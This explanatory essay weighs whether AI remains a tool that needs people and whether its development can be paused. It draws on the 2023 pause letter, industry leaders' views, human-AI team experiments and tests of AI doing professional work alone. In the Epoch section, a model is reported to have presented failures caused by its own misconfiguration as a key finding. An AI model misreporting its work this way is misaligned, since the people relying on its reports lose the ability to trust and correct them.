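# Embrace AI as a tool, or restrain it? The claims that AI still needs people and that it cannot be paused

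## The two claims and who makes them

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought only they could do, such as writing, programming and proving theorems. Two claims about how to respond to it often appear together. One is that AI is a tool that still needs people, so people should learn to use it well. The other is that nobody can pause AI development, because whoever stops will fall behind a rival company or country.

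Jamie Metzl, an American writer on technology and geopolitics, made both claims in a 2023 essay for Project Syndicate. Metzl wrote that a voluntary moratorium on AI development "simply will not work" because the potential benefits are too great and societies compete too hard, internally and with each other. Metzl argued that every person and organisation should instead prepare by breaking their work down into functions, deciding which ones people do better, which ones AI does better and which ones need both, and dividing the work accordingly.

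Someone could be right about one of these claims and wrong about the other, although they sound like a single piece of advice when joined like this. The claim that AI is a tool that still needs people is about what happens when a person and an AI system work together. The claim that AI cannot be paused is about how companies and governments behave towards each other.

Developers *train* an AI model by running large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. A big training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable of its time, and a *frontier developer* is a company that builds them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A *pause*, or *moratorium*, is a halt to training more capable models, either for a set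 time or until some condition holds. People can keep using existing models during a pause. *Pacing* means that developers slow the growth of AI capabilities, rather than halt it, so that safety work can keep up.

### The tool claim

Spelled out as an argument, the tool claim runs as follows.

1. AI systems produce useful work only when someone directs them, by setting a goal and supplying context, and checks what comes out.
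2. People supply the direction and the checking, and will go on doing so as the systems improve.
3. People who learn to do this well will prosper, and those who do not will lose ground to them.
4. So resisting AI is a mistake, and learning to use it is the sensible response.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, made a business version of the argument in September 2026. On stage with the US commerce secretary, he called the idea that all jobs will disappear "just nonsense", according to IANS's *AI will not wipe out jobs* (2026). He argued that AI will automate tasks and the skills that go with them, but that the purpose of the job will remain. Huang also expects artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work, within the next few years. Even then, he thinks companies will have to give their AI systems a purpose, context and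 relevant information, and that no firm will be able to just connect to a service and watch its productivity rise.

That makes Huang's version stronger than most, because it does not depend on AI being bad at anything. Even a brilliant new employee has to find out what the firm wants. But one manager can explain that, without the rest of the firm's former staff. AI could therefore still need people to direct and check it, but fewer of them.

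Tatyana Mamut puts the case more bluntly. She runs Wayfound, which sells software for managing AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). In *AI will take your job. Get over it*, Mamut (2025) tells readers to pay for the leading AI tools, develop their intuition and move towards work that depends on live human presence, such as sales, public speaking and litigation. Her argument holds only as long as AI remains unable to do the things she lists, which include sensing cultural shifts and anticipating how people will behave.

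The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a related view, that AI is a "normal technology" which people can keep under control as it spreads. *Pause AI?*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, turns the tool claim into a duty, arguing that developers should design systems that augment people instead of replacing them, and that people must answer for the results. This duty differs from Huang's prediction because rules might keep people checking AI's work long after their checks have stopped improving it. For example, a law can require a doctor to sign off on a diagnosis whether or not the doctor's reading makes it any better.

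Huang and Mamut both sell what they recommend, which is a reason to test their premises. Experiments can show whether human direction and checking add anything. If an AI system does as well alone as it does with a person in charge, the tool claim loses its support for that task. Wage and hiring records can help show whether skilled users prosper. Even Metzl, an advocate, expects many job categories to vanish, and he warns that workers who aren't displaced by an algorithm might be displaced by someone who works better with AI. His warning is about who will get the available jobs and leaves open how many there will be.

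The final step, from "skilled users prosper" to "resistance is a mistake", depends on the claim that AI cannot be paused. One worker cannot change how fast AI develops, so learning to use it may well be that worker's best response to whatever arrives. But governments, or a handful of large developers acting together, might be able to change the speed. Advice that is right for the worker does not settle what governments and developers should do, unless they are just as powerless to change it.

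### The open letter of March 2023

Many of the best-known statements of the cannot-pause claim are replies to one document. In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology, issued the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange that quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

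The labs were to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, which independent outside experts would audit. The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of compute, liability for harm that AI causes and public money for safety research. They did not ask anyone to give up AI, and wrote that society could enjoy an "AI summer" with the powerful systems already built, reaping the rewards and taking time to adapt.

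"More powerful than GPT-4" is a vague boundary. Nine days later, in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's staff proposed using the total computation in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power, so that a pause could cover every run above some threshold. Very few companies could carry out such runs. The pause would not affect research in general or systems already on the market.

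By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Signatories included the eminent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, whom the institute's staff had consulted on the draft. The economist Daron Acemoglu, the physicist John Hopfield, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Elon Musk and three research scientists at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also signed. The companies that would have had to pause were less receptive. *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (Meyer, 2023) found little response from OpenAI, Microsoft or Google a day after the news broke. Sundar Pichai, who heads Google's parent company Alphabet, soon declined to comply and said he preferred regulation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and said the company was not training GPT-5 at the time.

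No developer paused. When the six months ran out, the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, complained in a Future of Life Institute (2023) press release that the companies acknowledged massive risks and a possible need for a pause, yet would not or could not say when or how they might slow down. Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies and consumers had only sped up their adoption of AI. A year after publication, when the letter had more than 30,000 signatures, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the developers had if anything accelerated, investing vast sums in infrastructure to train still larger systems.

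This record is weaker evidence for the cannot-pause claim than it may look. The institute had asked for a voluntary halt, with no penalties or inspectors. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were caught in a "race to the bottom", and that he had not expected the letter to stop them. The appeal did not overcome competition between companies. No government imposed the moratorium that the signatories had named as the fallback, so the episode does not show what an enforced halt would have done.

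The argument that rivals would not catch up also depended on a pause too short to achieve its purpose. When asked whether other countries would catch up, the Future of Life Institute's staff answered that six months was too short for that. In the same document, they conceded that putting the proposed governance in place would "undoubtedly take longer". Anyone who wants a longer pause therefore needs a different answer about rivals.

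### Five readings of "cannot pause"

People who say that nobody can pause AI mean at least five different things, and different evidence bears on each.

1. *Stopping alone achieves nothing.* Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, opposed the six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China", as Prakash (2023), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*, reported. President Trump made a similar point in September 2026, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. The relevant facts are the size of the leader's lead, how quickly followers learn from the leader, and what rivals do when the leader slows. If followers get most of their progress by copying, a leader that stops slows them down as well.

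2. *Rivals will not agree to stop together.* Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said he did not understand who could stop, and asked whether every country in the world would agree to, as Pringle (2023), in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*, recorded. Evidence here includes what each side stands to gain or lose from a joint halt, how rival states have handled other dangerous technologies, and what governments do when someone makes them an offer. Beijing's first response to one American slowdown plan was to call it a Cold War script, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Gates's "every country" may set the bar too high, however. An agreement needs the states that host enough compute to train frontier models, which is a much shorter list.

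3. *Nobody could check an agreement.* The signatories of the Future of Life Institute letter asked for a "public and verifiable" pause, but they did not explain in it how anyone would verify one. The computer scientist Andrew Ng saw no realistic way to carry one out unless governments enforced it. What matters for this reading is whether inspectors can find large training runs by tracking chips and power use, and whether they would catch a cheat while there was still time to respond.

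4. *A pause would do more harm than good.* The O'Reilly essay includes the prediction that a pause would only help bad actors "to catch up or get ahead". Ng, who thought government enforcement would damage competition and innovation, also belongs here. To weigh this reading one has to estimate the benefits that a delay would postpone, the safety work that people would get done in the time, and who would gain ground meanwhile.

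5. *Technology advances whatever anyone decides.* Mamut recalls the workers who rioted against machines during industrialisation, "desperate to halt progress", while history marched on regardless. The evidence that counts is the record of technologies that people have paused, banned or abandoned.

These readings do not all support the same conclusion. Schmidt's remark about China is a reason not to stop alone, but the letter's signatories had asked for a pause that included everyone who mattered. To show that a joint pause is impossible, an advocate must add that rivals would refuse an agreement or that nobody could police one. The complaint that a pause would do harm is about its effects if it happened, not its feasibility. In conversation people switch between these readings, so they answer an objection to one by defending another.

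The inevitability thesis, that technology advances whatever anyone decides, is the broadest claim and the easiest to challenge. It is false as a general law if people have held back even one useful technology, and the letter lists several candidates in a footnote: human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them) and eugenics. These examples don't rule out a weaker version, that AI may be much harder to hold back than cloning was because it is so profitable and so useful to armies.

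Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, disputes even that. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and regulation changes where that is by rewarding some uses and punishing others. He sees the present race as the result of a few companies pursuing market share and investors' money with little to restrain them. Metzl's own reasons fit this account fairly well, since large benefits and fierce competition are incentives, and incentives work through decisions that people could make differently under other rules.

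Karpf's reply doesn't resolve the worries about rivals, because a rule made in Washington changes what is profitable in the United States much more than what is profitable in China. He objects that the AI industry wants to write and police its own rules, which he thinks is the government's job, but he isn't arguing for a halt.

### Four positions

Some people who fear AI still oppose a pause. Schmidt told an interviewer in 2023 that the concerns "could be understated" and worried about companies rushing out products they did not understand, but he opposed the pause. *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk’s call to pause new A.I. research* (Bove, 2023) reports that Gates was "scared" of AI in the wrong hands but, unlike the letter's signatories, opposed a pause because he thought it would leave the field to the "bad guys". Conversely, a programmer can use AI all day and still want the next training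 run stopped. Aguirre looks forward to advances in health care and science from AI, but argues that narrower, controllable systems can deliver them without ever larger models.

Each claim affects how much the other matters in practice. If AI stays a tool under human direction, there is less reason to want a pause, and if a pause is impossible, learning to use AI is most of what people can still do. But neither claim makes the other true, and accepting or rejecting each one gives four broad positions.

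Huang argues for adopting AI and competing. He told CBS News that the United States should move "as fast as we can", but that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products, according to the Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*. His view has hardened since August, when he said labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. By mid-September he put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, according to Dina (2026) in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*.

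Metzl supports both adopting AI and regulating it. He shares Huang's confidence in people working alongside AI, but he also sees risks, including autonomous weapons, rapid job losses and AI systems whose goals differ from ours. He wants stronger rules, with local, national and international institutions to enforce them. Someone can therefore believe that a pause will not work and still want AI regulated.

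Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants to slow AI development. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in September 2026 he published the most detailed plan of any industry leader for pacing development across companies and countries. Anthropic makes money when people adopt AI, so Amodei has good reason to want the claim that AI is a tool that still needs people to be true, yet he rejects the claim that no one can control the speed of development.

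Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, called for an indefinite halt to its development in March 2023, objecting that the open letter asked for too little. His concern is superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. He argued that making one safe might take decades of research, and that building one before that work is done could kill everyone. Because this argument doesn't depend on whether today's systems make good assistants, a reply has to address what later systems will do.

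## Experiments comparing people with AI, people alone and AI alone

Part of the tool claim is that people will keep directing and checking AI because the work is better when they do. To test this on a given task, researchers have to measure how well people do alone, how well the AI does alone, and how well the two do together. They call each condition an *arm* of the experiment.

Most workplace trials compare only two groups, workers who get an AI system and workers who carry on without one. If the first group does better, AI helps people, but the trial doesn't show whether people help the AI. Suppose translators score 60 out of 100 alone and 80 with an AI system. If the system would score 70 alone, the translators add 10 points, but if it would score 85, customers would get better translations from the system alone. The trial would show the same 20-point gain in both cases.

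The missing arm matters less where the law requires a person to decide, because using AI alone is then not an option.

### Human-computer chess

People have played chess with, against and without computers for decades. Computers overtook the best human players around 2000. The former world champion Garry Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, a 2010 essay for The New York Review of Books, that a $50 home program could crush most grandmasters.

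Between 2005 and 2008, organisers held eight "freestyle" chess tournaments open to people, programs and teams of both. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that a human-computer team consistently finished first, although the programs were already stronger than any person. Kasparov described how two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won one of these events against grandmasters who also had machines, and he credited the amateurs' skill in handling the computers. According to *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, the person's job was mostly to decide which program to follow when the programs disagreed.

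Tournament wins are a rough measure, since the winners may have had faster hardware. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, a statistical study from the University at Buffalo, uses a later program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves themselves. In a pool split evenly between freestyle entrants and computers from 2005 to 2008, the freestyle entrants produced 85 of the 100 performances that matched Stockfish's choices most often. However, their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'. The teams' advantage was therefore probably real, but not large enough to show up on every measure.

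Shoresh and Loewenstein ran simulations that suggest why it did not last. They paired Maia, a program that imitates a strong amateur, with Leela, a program that learned only by playing against itself. When the two chose different moves, a "manager" program picked between them. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Against a third program, Maia alone averaged 0.40 and Leela alone 0.35, but the pair averaged 0.54 with a manager that had learned from the results of earlier games. When the researchers replaced Leela with much stronger versions, the pair no longer did better than Leela alone. An idealised manager that could look ahead to the outcome of each choice still benefited from including Maia, so some of Maia's moves were still useful, but the ordinary managers could not identify them.

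In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may use any program they like. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, used to win by researching positions further than the programs could calculate. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) wrote that programs based on neural networks had changed everything in about two years. He took the title with only two more wins than losses, and one of the wins came from a clerical error. The next final ended in August 2025 after almost three years, with ten people sharing the title. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) recorded 126 draws in its 136 games. The other ten games had a winner only because one of the players, a former world champion, died.

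The draws show that no human-computer team can reliably beat another, but people may still add something, because two sides that both play almost perfectly will draw even if one is slightly better. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess* proposed an experiment that would settle whether they do, in which Edwards, with his usual set-up, would play an unmodified program run by a novice. According to Marginal Revolution, a program now does the job of choosing between chess programs, which people used to do. People therefore stayed useful for a decade or more after computers overtook them, and any advantage they still have is too small to win games.

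### The 2024 meta-analysis

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of many others. It covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each compared people with AI, people alone and AI alone. The experiments yielded 370 measured effects, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results are spread. A gain of a quarter of a standard deviation would move someone from the middle of a group to about the 60th percentile.

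On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

The average combines results that differed greatly depending on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Teams beat both partners by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study in which the AI was 73% accurate on each of two tasks. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust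 the AI's answer over their own.

The results also depended on the kind of task. Teams did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone when choosing from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 better when creating something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the effects came from creative tasks, and the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A possible reason is that creative work includes a lot of routine filling-in that a person can hand over to the AI.

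In more than 95% of the set-ups, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance, too few to support a conclusion about that approach. The averages are therefore mostly about people as final reviewers, the role they have under the tool claim. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference. The AI systems were much weaker than today's, so the results may not carry over fully. If better AI outperforms people on more tasks, moving those tasks from the bird group to the hotel group, and people keep working with it in the same way, teams would probably do worse than the AI alone more often.

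Vaccaro and colleagues think researchers should spend more effort on dividing tasks well between people and AI, and do not conclude that such teams are a bad idea. They left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone but that the two can do together, because those tasks have no solo score to compare with. This gap matters because the excluded tasks could include some of the best uses of AI.

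### Newer experiments in medicine

Ethan Goh and colleagues at Stanford ran the same comparison using a chatbot in 2024. They gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose and let a random half use GPT-4. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. Comparing only the two groups of doctors would have suggested that GPT-4 was nearly useless for diagnosis, when in fact the doctors were failing to benefit from it.

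Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to go for help. Given the descriptions directly, AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who looked for help in their usual way. Some of those using the models left out important details, and some ignored good suggestions.

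Both studies have a limitation that favours the tool claim. Even in the AI-alone arm, someone had already written up an imaginary patient's examination, decided which facts mattered and set them out clearly. In a clinic, that is a large part of a doctor's work. Huang's argument that companies must supply context applies here. The experiments show that doctors added little once the facts were on the page, but they did not test who should collect those facts.

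Doctors can also help without reviewing the AI's answer. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* combined answers from doctors and AI models, using more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 written cases. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of doctors or groups of AI systems, because doctors and AI make different kinds of mistakes, which tend to cancel out. Even a doctor who is less accurate than the AI can improve the combined answer, as long as the doctor's mistakes are different. But this method needs several people to give independent opinions, and none of them has to be skilled at using AI.

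### Productivity trials

The best-known evidence that AI makes workers more productive comes from two-arm studies, which compare people with AI to people without it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant in stages from 2020. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats. Agents who had it resolved about 15% more problems an hour. The least experienced gained around 30%, while the most experienced became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

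In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases and reports, and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those who could use it finished in about 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher, with the weaker writers gaining most.

The same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a trial with 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better. Those who had scored below average beforehand improved by 43%, and the others by 17%. The researchers also included a business problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. On that problem, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it.

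Novices gained most in all three studies, probably because the AI gave them some of what experts already knew. This benefits novices as long as they keep their jobs, but it weakens the claim that AI is a tool that rewards skill, because it narrows the gap between skilled and unskilled workers. None of the three studies measured whether the AI could have answered the customers or written the press releases alone.

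Experienced workers may benefit less from AI on work they know well, and it may even slow them down. In early 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly chose whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, with a plausible range from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed that it had saved 20%.

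That result is now out of date, and the newer one is hard to interpret. METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before were about 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits about 4% faster, although the plausible range for both groups included a small slowdown. METR's staff think the true gain is probably larger. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had withheld some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting any job that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred others.

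*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the same data, put the overall saving at 6%. The saving was 12% on tasks where the programmers had predicted that AI would help a lot, and 25% for the programmer who benefited most. Programmers therefore seem to have had some idea of where AI would be useful, even though the earlier group had misjudged its overall effect. The tools have improved again since these data were collected, so the estimates are weak evidence about current tools.

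### When a reviewer stops helping

A reviewer's own errors can cancel much of the benefit of checking an AI system's work. Suppose the system handles 1,000 cases and gets 10% of them wrong. A reviewer fixes 60% of its mistakes but also changes 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The reviewer therefore fixes 60 of the 100 mistakes and spoils 45 of the 900 correct answers. That leaves 85 errors, 15 fewer than without the review.

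Now suppose a new version of the system gets only 4% of 1,000 answers wrong, and the reviewer works as before. The reviewer fixes 24 of the 40 mistakes and spoils 48 of the 960 correct answers. That leaves 64 errors, compared with 40 if nobody had checked.

Let e be the AI's error rate, c the share of its mistakes that the reviewer fixes, and f the share of its correct answers that the reviewer spoils. Reviewing helps when e × c is greater than (1 − e) × f, which is the same as e being greater than f / (c + f). In this example, the break-even error rate is 0.05 / 0.65, or about 7.7%. If the AI's error rate fell to 1%, a reviewer who still fixed 60% of mistakes would help only if they spoiled fewer than about one in 165 correct answers.

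The break-even error rate depends heavily on how much harm a missed error does and how many errors the reviewer catches. If missing one of the AI's errors does five times as much harm as spoiling a correct answer, the review is worthwhile down to an error rate of about 1.6%. This is a good reason to keep people checking where a missed error could kill someone. But the mistakes that remain in a better system may be harder to spot, and if the reviewer catches only 30% of them, the break-even error rate rises to about 14%.

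The hotel and bird experiments fit this pattern. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in both, so the difference in results came from the people. At that error rate, human review reduces errors if the share of correct answers people spoil is less than about 37% of the share of wrong answers they fix. The bird-watchers stayed well below that limit and cut errors from 27% to 10%, while the people judging hotel reviews exceeded it and raised errors to 31%.

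Good reviewers are good mainly because they know things the AI doesn't. A doctor may have seen the patient, and a programmer may know why someone wrote an odd piece of code ten years ago. Reviewers catch fewer of the AI's mistakes when they over-rely on it, accepting its answers without really checking them. Over-reliance probably explains why consultants followed GPT-4 to the wrong answer. People who trust the AI too little overrule it when it is right. Many of Goh's doctors must have done this, or they would have scored closer to GPT-4. It is hard to fix one problem without making the other worse, because telling people to be more sceptical makes them reject good answers along with bad ones.

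### Loss of skill

A person who leaves the work to AI may also become a worse reviewer over time. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied this in 2025 at four Polish centres that had started using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

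A fall of that size in a few months is worrying if loss of skill caused it. But the researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and the later patients may have had fewer growths. The fall also does not mean that patients were worse off overall, since AI may find growths that doctors miss. It does undermine the idea that doctors can take over whenever the AI fails.

Related experiments test whether using AI keeps people from learning new skills. In 2026 Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which high-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice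 problems but did worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave tutor-like hints avoided this harm. If novices gain most from AI today but learn less while using it, there may be fewer experts later to check its work.

### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors, all reported in 2026, had very different results. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google and Fab AI, covered 1,763 pupils in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Teachers in a random half of the classes used Google's AI tutor in two lessons a week for eight weeks. In these lessons, the teacher introduced the topic, had pupils work with the tutor in pairs, then led a discussion and summed up. Test scores in those classes rose by 0.26 standard deviations more than in the others, with a wide plausible range of 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran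 the tests. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained most, the reverse of the pattern among support agents and writers.

Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. Pupils who had fallen behind in mathematics practised on the Khan Academy website during daily sessions and could open an AI tutor, Khanmigo, with one click. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about as much as would be expected from the same practice without AI. Most pupils hardly used the tutor. They turned to it in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and usually sent it one or two words or clicked on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the tutor was available to a keen student, but "most students don't use it that way". In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan instead emphasises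 the estimated gain of 0.14 standard deviations from a full year of active participation. That is a fair measure of the whole programme, but it doesn't separate the tutor's effect from that of the practice.

Giving students an AI tutor seemed to do harm in a trial at the University of Maryland. Liu, Sweet and colleagues ran the trial with 30 instructors and 2,379 students in autumn 2025 and reported it in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Classes with the tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower than classes in the same course without it, and their recorded participation in online activities such as quizzes and discussions was 0.90 standard deviations lower. About three-quarters of the students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and few were for practice.

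The tutor seems unlikely to have caused so large a drop. Only about 15% of the students who had access used it even once, according to Bartanen (2026), *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If the whole effect came through those students, and the same share used the tutor in the classes compared, their grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to put an average student near the bottom of the class. Only two instructors finished the term with the tutor set to guide students towards an answer instead of giving it to them. The trial is therefore poor evidence that AI tutoring harms students, but it does show that making a tool available can achieve little by itself.

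In a larger university trial, instructors designed their own AI tools for their courses, with technical help (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*). They built practice tutors, coaches that answered with questions, and role-playing exercises with simulated clients. Among about 7,200 students, scores in exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. The trial was too small to show which designs worked best, and it covered mostly applied science and mathematics courses.

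The Sierra Leone and 19-university trials support the part of the tool claim about learning to use AI well. In both, teachers who knew their students decided what the AI was for and built it into the course. But the trials compared teachers who used AI with teachers who did not, and neither tested AI teaching alone. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors planned lessons, taught and set practice problems for the GRE, an American exam for graduate-school applicants, and their students learned as much as those with human tutors. People preparing for such an exam may need less encouragement than a 13-year-old who is behind in mathematics. The study also did not include human tutors working with AI, so it is still unknown whether a teacher would have added anything to those lessons.

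## Tests of AI working alone on professional tasks

Most of the experiments above used AI as a helper or asked it for a single answer. Researchers have also given AI systems whole professional tasks to do without help, such as writing a research report or changing a company's software, and graded the results by the standard an employer or client would use. The scores and mistakes show how much AI can finish alone and what people still supply.

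How relevant these tests are to the tool claim depends on why the work needs people. People may improve the *quality* of the result. They may be needed for *accountability*, because someone has to answer for the result by explaining it, correcting it, paying compensation or losing a licence. Or the *law* may reserve a step for a person, however well a machine would do it. Tests that grade finished work measure only quality, so even a perfect score would not remove the need for accountability or change the law. But those two reasons may not keep many people employed, since one person can sign off thousands of results without improving any of them.

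### Epoch AI's own work

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, tested whether AI could do its staff's jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the researchers gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task.

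Epoch's researchers graded the results against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean they could hand the task over to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November, gives results for newer models, again graded by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many *benchmarks* (standard tests for AI) into one scale, so the index did not reflect the 17-point gap between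 them. If the October and November scores are comparable, Anthropic's best model improved by 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's did not improve.

A report can meet most of its requirements and still be unusable, so a score of 82% may overstate how close a model is to success. Suppose a report has ten requirements and a model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It would meet all ten only 14% of the time. To produce an acceptable report half the time, it would need a 93% chance on each. Real failures are not independent, and Hong and colleagues warn that models may be meeting the easier requirements and repeatedly missing the hard ones.

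The mistakes in October were mostly errors of judgement. While running a small experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style, but crammed so much information into a chart that it was hard to read, whereas one of Epoch's designers had made a clean, simple one. In November Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests that asking the same models to check their own work would not have fixed these problems.

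Epoch therefore still needs its staff for quality, but AI failed every task partly because of which tasks were left in the test. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If researchers drop each task once AI can do it, AI will always seem to fail at everything, however much of the work it has taken over. The test was also harsher than a real job because it allowed only one attempt, while a new employee would get comments on a first draft.

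### Research on AI itself

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete tasks from the company's own researchers without any human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

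Between August and mid-October, the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. AI agents are best known for writing code, but this code has to work with a large existing system, which may be why they succeeded less often.

These tasks are real, which in one respect makes them better evidence than an invented test. But OpenAI's researchers chose what to delegate, and probably kept back work they expected the agents to fail. They may also have changed what they delegated between March and October, so OpenAI cautions that the rise does not measure only the agents' improvement.

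Even an agent that fails more than half the time can save a researcher time if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task would take a person h hours, the agent succeeds with probability p, and checking takes c hours. If a failed attempt is worthless and the person has to start again, delegating takes c + (1 − p) × h hours on average, which saves time if c is less than p × h. For a three-hour task, checking would have to take less than about 41 minutes at March's success rate, or 83 minutes at October's. So the agents are useful, but the researcher still has to find out which attempts failed.

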